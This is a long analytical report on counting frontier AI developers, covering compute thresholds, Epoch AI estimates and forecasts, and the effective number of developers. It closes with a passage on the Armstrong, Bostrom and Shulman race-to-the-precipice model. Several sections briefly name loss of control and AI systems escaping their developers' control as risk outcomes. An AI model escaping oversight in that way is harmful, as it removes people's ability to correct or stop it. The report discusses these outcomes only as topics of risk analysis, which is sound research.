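# The number of frontier AI developers and its effect on risk

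## What is counted and what it is meant to predict

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are organisations that can train artificial intelligence models at or near the largest scale of their time. Few others can join them, because a leading model takes specialised staff, huge amounts of data and a great many chips. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing one from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Many people who worry about AI are concerned about how many such developers there are. They claim that the number N of actors able to train systems above a given level predicts how hard those actors race one another and how stable the situation is.

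OpenAI wrote in its Charter, a public statement of its principles, that it feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes that line in arguing that competition may push developers into a race to the bottom, where rivals cut precautions step by step to get ahead. This concern does not depend on the number of developers, since two firms could race like that and so could ten. The economist Li Gan, however, argues in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) that more labs make each lab race harder. The argument requires that, if every lab puts the same share of its computing into research, the danger from the whole industry is the same whether three labs do the work or six. This condition separates how hard each developer races from how many separate sources of danger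 exist, which people tend to confuse.

The claim is still vague. An "actor" could be a company or a country, a "level" could be an amount of computing or a test score, and the number of actors could predict danger without causing it.

### Training compute

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting a large set of numbers, its parameters, in response to data so that its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second. A week at that speed is about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Reaching 10^26 FLOP, a figure that appears in several regulations, would take about 10,000 of these chips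 a year at their rated speed, and more in practice because chips rarely run that fast.

A compute threshold is a level of training compute above which a regulator or researcher counts a model or its developer. Some thresholds are fixed, such as 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act. Others move with the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) also considers a threshold that includes every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. The choice affects N a good deal, because more developers can reach a fixed threshold as chips improve, while a moving threshold drops those that fail to keep up. A report that N has doubled is therefore hard to interpret unless it gives the threshold.

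Compute stands in for a system's abilities because it is much easier to measure. Tests of ability go out of date and need a finished model, whereas a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and the company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model's design. The justification for using compute this way has three steps. More compute goes with lower loss, meaning smaller errors when the model predicts data, in regular patterns that researchers call scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on useful tasks. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong aims.

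All three links are loose. Heim and Koessler point out that larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and that some abilities seem to arrive in jumps. How much risk a capability creates also depends on things outside the model, such as how many attackers want to use it and how well society can absorb an attack. They conclude that compute works as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that nobody should use compute alone to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, because it is an even less direct measure of risk than capability is.

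Counting developers by compute has also become harder since those two papers appeared. Bengio and colleagues describe how capability gains increasingly come from work done after the main training run and from letting a model compute for longer when it answers. They also describe distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation can't advance the frontier, since it needs a stronger model to copy, but it can bring a developer close behind for far less compute. A count based on compute can therefore miss organisations that matter. The count can also depend on which stages of training are included. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run, partly because later training usually added around 1% to the total. California's lawmakers included the later stages, so a developer near the threshold could be counted under one rule but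 not the other.

### Models, developers, parents and states

The Californian law, as given in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), is a useful guide to what one might count because it distinguishes between models, developers and large developers. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a person, which in law includes a company, that has trained such a model or begun to. A large frontier developer is one whose annual revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Affiliates are firms that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it.

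Take an invented case. Seven models lie above the line. Four companies made them, two of the four belong to the same parent, and three of the four are in one country while the last is in another. N is then seven if we count models, four for developers, three for parent companies and two for states. All four figures are correct. Kumar and Manning count models, for instance, because they want to know how many a regulator will have to deal with, and their totals would badly mislead anyone who read them as numbers of competitors. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by specialists in AI and international relations, the racers are states, above all the United States and China. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly means AI that can match people across most intellectual work.)

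The sensible unit to count is whoever makes the decision that creates the risk. A company's managers decide how long to test a model before release, so it makes sense to count developers when predicting whether they will cut testing short, unless one parent company sets the deadlines for two of them. Governments decide whether to threaten or attack one another, so the number of companies may hardly matter for predicting those conflicts.

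The number of people able to use a model is easy to mistake for N. When a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone with the hardware can download its trained parameters and run it, where previously only a handful of people might have been able to use it. The number of organisations able to train a model at that level stays the same.

### Four meanings of "risk"

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. This definition does not specify which harm, and in writing about the number of developers, "risk" can refer to at least four outcomes.

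The first risk is an accident, in particular loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. This may hurt the developer along with everyone else. The second is misuse, in which a system follows the instructions of a user who wants to do harm, for example by attacking a power grid or making a biological weapon. The third is conflict between states, which could break out over AI even if every system worked as designed, for example because one government feared that another was about to gain a decisive lead. RAND, the American research institute, names all three as dangers that a country should weigh when deciding whether to speed up its work on AGI.

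The fourth outcome is that one group gains power that nobody else can check. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, lists "human takeover", by whoever controls superintelligence, as a separate challenge from a takeover by AI. The distinction matters here because a perfectly safe and obedient system would make human takeover easier.

Other writers classify the risks differently. *Advanced AI governance*, a survey of the field, describes one scheme that sorts them into accidents, misuse and "structure", where structural harms come more from the situation people are in than from anyone's mistake or malice. Legal definitions can be narrower. California's lawmakers limited catastrophic risk to single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over a billion dollars of damage. In addition, a model must have helped make a weapon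 of mass destruction, committed a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. This definition covers accidents and misuse, but not a bloodless seizure of power or a war that starts from fear of a rival's progress.

These outcomes need to be kept separate because the same change in N can make one more likely and another less likely. Suppose a government merges its country's four frontier developers into one national project. No domestic competitor can beat the project to market, which removes one reason to skimp on testing, so the chance of an accident may fall. But whoever runs the project has no domestic rival with comparable systems, so the chance of unchecked power goes up. Whether the merger made the country safer overall depends on how much each outcome matters.

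### Two borrowed ideas

Both halves of the claim draw on older theory. The half about stability comes from the study of international relations, where polarity means the number of leading powers in a system. A system with one is unipolar, with two bipolar, and with three or more multipolar. Stability there means the chance that the system keeps its main features and avoids large-scale war or a comparable breakdown. Scholars have long disagreed about which arrangement is the most stable, so the view that more poles bring more danger is one position in an unresolved dispute.

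Applying the idea to AI takes some care, because the theory's poles are states with armies and no government above them. Six companies in one country answer to the same courts and police, so calling them six poles ignores most of what the theory is about. A unipolar system also requires one power to be far ahead of the rest, but the only developer above a compute threshold might have a rival just below it.

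The half about racing comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two developers each decide whether to test for longer or release at once, and each developer's result is scored from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If both test, each gets 3. If only one tests, it gets 1 and the other gets 4. If both release, each gets 2. Releasing is one point better whatever the rival does, so the Nash equilibrium is for both to release, and each gets 2 when it could have had 3 if both had tested.

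The scores are made up, and the result depends on them. If a hasty release were dangerous enough to the developer that made it, the 4 might drop below 3, and then testing by both would be an equilibrium too. An extra rival can affect the result by changing the scores, for instance by making a careful developer less likely to come first. An equilibrium also need not be safe. Two developers that both rush are in equilibrium because neither has a reason to stop, but their situation may be unstable in the everyday sense.

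### Cause or mere sign

If the number of frontier developers and danger rise together, the extra developers may be making the world more dangerous, or something else may be increasing both.

Cheaper computing could raise both N and misuse, even if no developer did anything to cause the misuse. Heim and Koessler note that when the price of compute falls, more actors can afford to cross a given threshold. The same fall in price could put dangerous capabilities within reach of people who want to misuse them. Expected profits could also affect both N and risk. If investors come to expect enormous profits from advanced AI, new firms will enter, and existing firms will have more reason to hurry even if no one enters. N can also reflect how concentrated computing is. Kumar and Manning point out that if the largest training run in a year uses half of that year's training compute, at most two developers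 can work at that scale. Danger could also affect N, as when a frightening accident leads a government to shut developers down or merge them.

Suppose a regulator closes half the frontier developers, while chip prices, expected profits and researchers' freedom to work elsewhere stay the same. Danger should fall if N is a cause of it, but if N is only a sign, the closures will achieve little because the pressure to hurry and the access to cheap compute remain. The difference between a cause and a sign may not matter much to a forecaster, since a sign can predict well for as long as its link to the danger holds. For anyone who proposes to *change* N, it is the most important question about the claim.

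### How N could act on risk

N could affect risk in several ways. The most discussed is that a race puts pressure on developers to cut safety. In Gan's account, each lab gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed adds, and a new rival can worsen that imbalance. N could also matter without a race, because every developer is one more place where a system might escape control or a thief might steal a model, so the chances of failure may add up even among careful organisations.

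A third outcome that N might affect is agreement among developers. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes how Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier", and how the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. A pact to do this may be harder to reach and to police with ten parties than with three. Where the actors are states, N might also affect the chance of war, which is the outcome that theories of polarity address.

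Having more developers can also reduce some risks, because rivals can monitor one another and a developer with strong competitors will find it harder to seize unchecked power. The number of developers may matter less than how evenly matched they are. A field with one leader and five distant followers is very different from a field of six equals, though both have six developers.

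## How many developers are above the line, and what moves the number

Counting frontier developers requires choosing what to count, setting a threshold, estimating the training compute that developers keep secret, and removing duplicates. Each step can change the answer a lot. In mid-2025, for example, the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models that had probably taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Twelve developers made them: seven American (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Nvidia and Inflection), three Chinese (ByteDance, Zhipu and Huawei), one French (Mistral) and one Saudi (Aramco). The count was therefore 33, 12 or 4, depending on whether one counted models, developers or countries.

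The threshold matters just as much, and the same list gives a count of twelve, five or two developers depending on where it is set. By Epoch's estimates, only two developers had passed 10^26 FLOP: xAI with Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. If the threshold instead moves with the largest model, and we count every developer with a model within a factor of ten of Grok-3, the cut-off is 4.6 × 10^25 and OpenAI, Google and Meta also pass, making five. Google passes narrowly, and Meta only because of Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training.

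### Estimating what developers don't publish

Training compute is easy to calculate when a developer discloses its model's size and the amount of training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is Epoch's figure. Epoch estimated GPT-4's training compute from the number of chips and how long OpenAI ran them.

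For many other models, Epoch AI had to estimate compute from test scores. It took models whose compute it knew, fitted a curve relating score to compute for each test, and read off the compute that matched the unknown model's score. Its estimate was the median across tests. To check the method, Epoch AI left out each known model in turn and estimated its compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. That is accurate enough to tell a huge model from a small one, but not to tell whether a model near the threshold is above or below it. For example, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it.

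The count of two above 10^26 is even less certain, and the true count could easily have been one or three. Epoch labelled its figure for Claude Opus 4 "speculative" and thought the true value was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. It estimated OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, and if that was too low by the average error, the true value was above 10^26.

Duplicates inflate a count of models much more than a count of developers. Epoch left out variants that developers had built on a model already on the list, such as the many versions of Llama 3.1. But it listed OpenAI's o1 and o3 separately, even though it thought both were probably built on an existing frontier model. Merging them would lower the count of 33 models without changing the count of 12 developers. The developer count is affected more by missing organisations and by including ones that have stopped competing. Epoch found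 another 22 models that it could not confidently rule out, including Kling, a video generator made by Kuaishou, which is not one of the 12 developers. Inflection, on the other hand, was still on the list more than a year after Microsoft had hired most of its staff. A list of every model ever trained above a threshold can only grow, even if the number of developers still competing falls.

### The thresholds in current law

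The European Union has the lowest of the main legal thresholds. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Its provider then has extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. Under *Article 52* (official text as of July 2026), the provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models on other grounds, and it must publish a list of those it classes as posing systemic risk. The number of developers with these duties can therefore be higher or lower than the number above the compute threshold.

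New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same 10^26 compute threshold as California's SB 53, and both laws put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on regulating the compute that models use when they answer, lists a federal reporting threshold of 10^26 as revoked. By Epoch's mid-2025 figures, twelve developers were above the European compute threshold and two were above the American one.

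Regulators mostly have to rely on developers' own reports of these numbers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK have not set up any independent technical way to check reported training compute or whether developers have disclosed all their training runs. Developers can also legally stay below a threshold by using less compute to train a system and more when it answers. *Beyond Training* illustrates this with a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in a system that reasons at length or tries many answers. Neither the European law nor the revoked American order counted the extra compute used to answer.

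Without the compute condition, the number of developers is much larger. The EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office wrote that month to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined its informal talks on compliance. That count leaves out companies that had done either, so the total number of firms providing general-purpose models must be higher.

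### The count since mid-2025

Outsiders have found it harder to update the list since then. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times of several of their most resource-intensive models. The better estimation methods use these figures as inputs.

We can still ask who *could* train above 10^26 FLOP, which is closer to the definition of a frontier developer. Nvidia's H100 chip, a common reference point, has a theoretical peak of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. If a developer gets a quarter of that in practice and trains for 100 days, about the length of recent frontier runs, each chip contributes 4.3 × 10^21 FLOP. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would then take around 23,000 chips. Renting them at $2 to $3 per chip-hour would cost roughly $110 million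 to $170 million.

Five developers were far above that by the end of 2025. The smallest of the five in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) had the equivalent of 615,000 H100s, more than 25 times what the calculation requires. So N was at least five for a threshold of 10^26, and probably higher, because these five used less than half of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total in operation at about 16 million H100-equivalents, enough for almost 700 clusters of the required size. A worldwide shortage of chips therefore can't be keeping N small at this threshold, although most of those chips are used for other work and a frontier developer also needs staff and data.

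### Forecasts with fixed and moving thresholds

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would pass various thresholds through 2028. They projected the total compute available for AI, growing about 4.1 times a year, and assigned 40% of it to training released models at first and 30% later. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. Running this 1,000 times with varying assumptions gave them 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26, both as 90% intervals. Their medians were:

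| Year | Above 10^25, running total | Above 10^26, running total | Within a factor of ten of the largest, new that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 15 |

Comparing the columns is a little misleading because the fixed thresholds have running totals and the moving one has annual figures. The median forecast for new models above 10^25 each year roughly doubles, from about 22 in 2025 to about 48 in 2028, while the running total nearly quadruples.

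The moving count is stable at other widths too: about 7 models a year within half an order of magnitude of the largest (a factor of roughly three), and 21 to 22 within one and a half (a factor of roughly thirty). This stability comes almost entirely from an assumption. In the central version of the model, the compute spent on models up to a given size is proportional to that size. Dividing the compute spent at each size by the size itself gives the number of models there. Adding these up from the cut-off to the largest run gives

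number of models ≈ 2.3 × d / s

where d is the width of the band in orders of magnitude, s is the largest run's share of the year's training compute, and 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. The middle value that Kumar and Manning use for s is 0.158. The formula then gives 7, 15 and 22 for the three widths, which are their medians. Neither the year nor the total amount of compute appears in it.

The formula fits the past reasonably well. The largest run took 46% of training compute in 2020, which implies 5 models within a factor of ten of it, and there were 7. In 2022 it took 15%, which implies 15, and there were 16. But the share varied a lot, and the number of models in the band went from 7 in 2020 to 19 in 2021 and back to 11 in 2023. A regulator who adopts a moving threshold should expect the count to have no strong trend, but not to stay at 15, since Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals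 run from 6 to 35.

One kind of moving threshold can't measure growth at all, because its definition fixes the number of places. Epoch AI, for example, calls a model "frontier" if it was among the top ten by training compute when it came out. In April 2025 the cut-off was the top five. A rule like this is still useful for following the leaders.

### Epoch's forecast for 10^26

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published five weeks after Kumar and Manning's paper, starts from the largest training run instead of the total compute. Epoch AI projected the size of that run from investment in the cluster, chip performance per dollar, and the length of the run. It also projected how many notable models appear each year, how many of them come within a factor of ten of the largest, and how compute spreads across the rest. "Notable" models are those that advanced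 the state of the art, attracted many citations or users, cost a lot to train, or mattered historically. Epoch AI then drew models at random from the projected distribution and counted those above each threshold.

Their median scenario has about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. It assumes that the largest cluster costs $200 billion by 2030. They first assumed $300 billion, but lowered it after finding that the projected training would need more electricity than seemed plausible. In the conservative scenario, investment levels off at $30 billion per cluster, only one or two developers keep spending at that level, and the 2030 count is 61. In the aggressive scenario, a single cluster costs $1 trillion, more than 50 models a year come close to the largest, and the 2030 count is 528.

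Epoch AI also tested the method on past data. Using only data up to 2022, its forecast of the number of new models in 2024 was off by an average of 5 across four thresholds. With data up to 2019, the average error was 8.5. Epoch AI had earlier projected that top models would pass 10^26 in 2024 if compute kept growing fourfold a year. That was slightly too early, as the first such model it identified, Grok-3, came out in February 2025.

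Nobody outside the companies can say whether the figure of 30 is about to come true, because the developers most likely to have such models stopped publishing the details. The inputs are easier to check. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that frontier training compute is growing by a factor of 5 a year, compared with 4.6 in the median scenario, and that chip performance per dollar is growing 49% a year, compared with about 30%. Both would put more models over a fixed line. But the scenario also assumed 18% more notable models each year, and Stanford HAI counted 95 in 2025, slightly fewer than in 2024. Some of that dip may disappear as late entries are added, which is how Epoch explained earlier dips.

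The two forecasts are close for the near term. Kumar and Manning's median is 24 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026. The agreement between the forecasts is weaker support than it would be if they were independent, because both teams fitted their methods to Epoch's database.

Neither forecast gives the number of *developers*. The growth in models that Kumar and Manning forecast could happen without any new developers. If the twelve developers on the mid-2025 list each trained two more models a year above 10^25 FLOP and nobody else joined them, there would be 117 such models by the end of 2028, which is inside Kumar and Manning's interval. With three a year each, there would be 159, close to their median of 165. Epoch's researchers named forecasting the number of developers as a priority for future work because it would show how competitive AI development is likely to become.

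### The effective number of developers

A plain count gives the largest and smallest developers equal weight. The effective number of developers accounts for differences in size. To calculate it, we square each developer's share of some resource, add the squares, and divide one by the sum. Five equal developers each have a share of 0.2, so the squares add up to 0.2 and the effective number is 5. If one of the five had 96% of the resource and the others had 1% each, the effective number would be about 1.1.

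Epoch AI has estimated how much computing five leading developers used in December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.743 | 1.251–2.185 | 0.284 | 0.081 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.583 | 1.008–2.549 | 0.258 | 0.067 |
| Anthropic | 1.190 | 0.842–1.717 | 0.194 | 0.038 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.996 | 0.606–1.638 | 0.163 | 0.026 |
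| SpaceXAI | 0.615 | 0.551–0.700 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| Total | 6.127 | | 1 | 0.222 |

One divided by 0.222 is about 4.5, which is close to five, so by this measure the five were fairly evenly matched, even though OpenAI had nearly three times as much computing power as SpaceXAI, xAI's successor within SpaceX.

The effective number of 4.5 is imprecise because the intervals around the estimates are wide. It falls to about 3.6 with the values in those intervals that make the five developers most unequal, and rises to about 4.9 with the values that make them most equal. Both extremes are unlikely, since several estimates would have to be wrong in particular directions at once.

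Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains where the uncertainty comes from. OpenAI disclosed its electrical capacity, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch converted this to a number of chips using Nvidia's sales. For Anthropic, the main evidence is a memo that its rival OpenAI sent to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic's spending may have risen late in the year, or its chips may have been cheaper. Chip use by Google's and Meta's AI labs is hard to estimate because the labs share chips with the parent company's other work, such as choosing which ads to show.

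The figures count the chips a developer uses, whoever owns them. They cover all computing for AI research, training and serving users, so they aren't shares of training compute. OpenAI, for example, used about half of its 2025 computing to serve users and the rest for research and development.

Including only five developers limits the result more than any of this, since the effective number can't exceed the number of developers included. Suppose five more developers had 200,000 H100-equivalents each. The plain count would double to ten, but the effective number would rise only from 4.5 to 6.0. The effective number is therefore useful for estimating how many organisations are seriously competing for the lead, but it gives small developers too little weight if each extra organisation brings its own chance of an accident.

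The effective number can also change when no developer enters or leaves. In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent its Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. Moving that much compute from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the December 2025 figures, with everything else unchanged, lowers the effective number from 4.5 to 4.2, although there are still five developers.

### Rising costs and cheaper training

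The largest training runs are getting more expensive, while a run of any given size is getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold each year and training costs grow 3.5-fold, with better chips accounting for most of the difference.

A developer that keeps its budget constant can raise N under a fixed threshold and soon afterwards lower it under a moving one. If a developer matches the largest run of its day, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and then holds its budget constant, better chips still let it train with about 1.5 times more compute each year. It passes the fixed threshold of 10^26 after one year and nine months and joins that count. Two months later, its runs are less than a tenth the size of the largest run at that time, so it drops out of the moving count.

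Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability by an estimated factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. Combined with better chips, they would make that capability about 3 to 8 times cheaper to reach each year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown (2023), describes two consequences. The access effect is that more actors can train a model of a given performance. The performance effect is that each actor gets better performance from the compute it already has, so the largest spenders tend to reach new capabilities first. The number of developers able to build last year's best model can therefore grow quickly while only a few can build this year's.

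Staying in the smaller group takes enormous revenue or investors willing to wait for returns. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. China's six leading AI firms earned about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

### Copying and open weights

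Copying a stronger model through distillation helps developers that can't pay for a frontier training run, but sources disagree about how much it has helped. Reuters reported in November 2026, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, that an unnamed US official considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, some developers that look like frontier competitors would fall behind without access to American models, and counting them as independent sources of new capabilities would overstate N.

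Open-weight models help newcomers in a similar way, by letting them start from somebody else's finished model. They can also reduce N, since a company that can download a good model has less reason to train its own. Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the strongest open-weight model for cyber capabilities, GLM-5.3 from Z.ai (listed as Zhipu in the mid-2025 list), scored where closed models had been 6 to 7 months earlier. Whether someone who modifies such a model counts as a developer depends on the definition. European guidelines that Epoch AI cites treat the result as a new model if the changes took more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1-405B that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to cross the European threshold by itself.

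Several companies with very different resources released open-weight models in late 2026. Mistral, already on the 2025 list, released the trillion-parameter Large 4 (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). Amazon released Ergo in December. In *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), The Rundown AI reported that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, beat Ergo on two coding tests. These results show that more companies are competing just behind the leaders, but not how many are above 10^26 FLOP. Large 4's parameter count isn't enough to determine whether it passed that threshold, because training compute also depends on the amount of data and on how many of the parameters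 the model uses for each token.

### Chip controls, mergers and exits

Governments can also reduce the number of frontier developers. For years the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese developers could still rent them in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented chips abroad.

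A delay like that could move Moonshot in and out of a moving count. If the frontier grows 5 times a year, a model a third the size of the largest run on its release day would no longer be within a factor of ten of the largest run after about nine months. A developer that released such a model every six months would always be counted, while one that released every twelve months would be left out a quarter of the time. With a fixed threshold, the delay would make no difference to a developer that had already crossed it. Controls may also encourage domestic suppliers. Huawei trained Pangu Ultra, one of the 33 models on the 2025 list, on its own chips.

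Mergers and exits are harder to date than entries. When xAI became part of SpaceX, N stayed the same because the combined company kept training models. Inflection remained a company after Microsoft hired its leaders, but it no longer competed at the frontier. A developer can also leave the frontier more gradually by renting out its chips. SpaceXAI rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, but it isn't clear that it is leaving, because it was also planning a major expansion of Colossus 2.

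Consolidation could go much further without any mergers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and their compute grows a third faster than the world's, they would have around 80% within five years. Dozens of developers might be above 10^26 FLOP by then, with only two able to attempt the largest training runs.

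## The first race model, in which extra teams usually reduce safety

An extra developer can increase risk even if it never wins the race, because the others may take fewer precautions to stay ahead of it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical model of this effect, which several later models extend.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner's safety is s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The disaster is equally bad for everyone.

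A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 1 doesn't require hatred. A company that cares only about profit and expects the loser to earn nothing has an enmity of 1, because it earns nothing whether a rival succeeds or a disaster happens.

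μ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point. If μ is 1, that equals the whole gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams, so any team that takes no precautions beats any team that takes all of them. If μ is 4, it is only a quarter of the gap, and a strong team can often take every precaution and still win.

How much safety the teams choose in equilibrium depends on what they know about capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for teams that know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

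### Teams that know nobody's capability

Here, no team knows its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Since all the teams are in the same position, they choose the same s in equilibrium, and each wins with probability 1/n.

Now suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, however many teams there are. Winning is worth s to the team, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es and the expected gain is εes/μ. The cut also has a cost. If the team wins, which it would have done anyway with probability 1/n, a disaster is now more likely by ε, so the expected cost is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives

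s = μ / (en)

up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

For a given level of safety, extra teams leave the gain from cutting corners unchanged, but they make each team less likely to win and so less likely to face the risk created by its own poor precautions. A team with one rival wins half the time, while a team with nine rivals wins only a tenth of the time. The formula contains the number of teams, n, and their enmity, e, only as a product, so ten teams with an enmity of 0.1 are exactly as careful as two teams with an enmity of 0.5. If enmity is zero, every team chooses complete safety, however many teams there are.

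### Teams that know only their own capability

A strong team can take more precautions than a weak one and stay competitive, so a team that knows its own capability x uses it to choose a safety level s(x). In equilibrium, all teams follow the same rule, and a stronger team always has a higher score. A team therefore wins if all n − 1 of its rivals are weaker, which has probability (x/μ)^(n−1).

Suppose again that the team cuts its safety by ε. This lets it overtake rivals that are slightly stronger than it is. Scores rise with capability at the rate 1 − s′(x), where s′ is the slope of s, so the cut is worth as much as an extra ε/(1 − s′(x)) of capability. The team's chance of winning goes up by

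ε(n − 1)x^(n−2) / [(1 − s′(x))μ^(n−1)]

and each extra win is worth es(x). The cost is ε times the probability that the team would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the cost and cancelling leaves e(n − 1)s(x) = x(1 − s′(x)). A straight line through the origin solves this equation. Putting in s(x) = kx gives k = 1/(en − e + 1), so

s(x) = x / (en − e + 1)

again up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.5, a team needs a capability of 1.5 before it chooses complete safety against one rival, and a capability of 3 before it does so against four.

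The overall chance of disaster is the average of 1 − s(x) over the possible capabilities x of the winner, who is always the strongest team. With K = en − e + 1, this chance is 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)K] when μ is less than K, and (K/μ)^n/(n + 1) when μ is larger.

### Teams that know everyone's capability

When all capabilities are public, the result depends on the gap between the two strongest teams. If the leader is ahead by Δ, its safety in equilibrium is

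s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. At this level the runner-up has nothing to gain by overtaking. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is 0.2 ahead, so that the leader's safety is 0.4. If the runner-up lets the leader win, it gets half of 0.4, which is 0.2. To win, it would have to make up the missing 0.2 of capability by choosing a safety level just below 0.2, and then its own success would be worth just under 0.2 to it. In general, the runner-up can win only with a safety level just below s − Δ, and it is indifferent when s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which gives the formula. If the leader were more careful than this, the runner-up would undercut it. If the leader were less careful, it would be taking risks for nothing.

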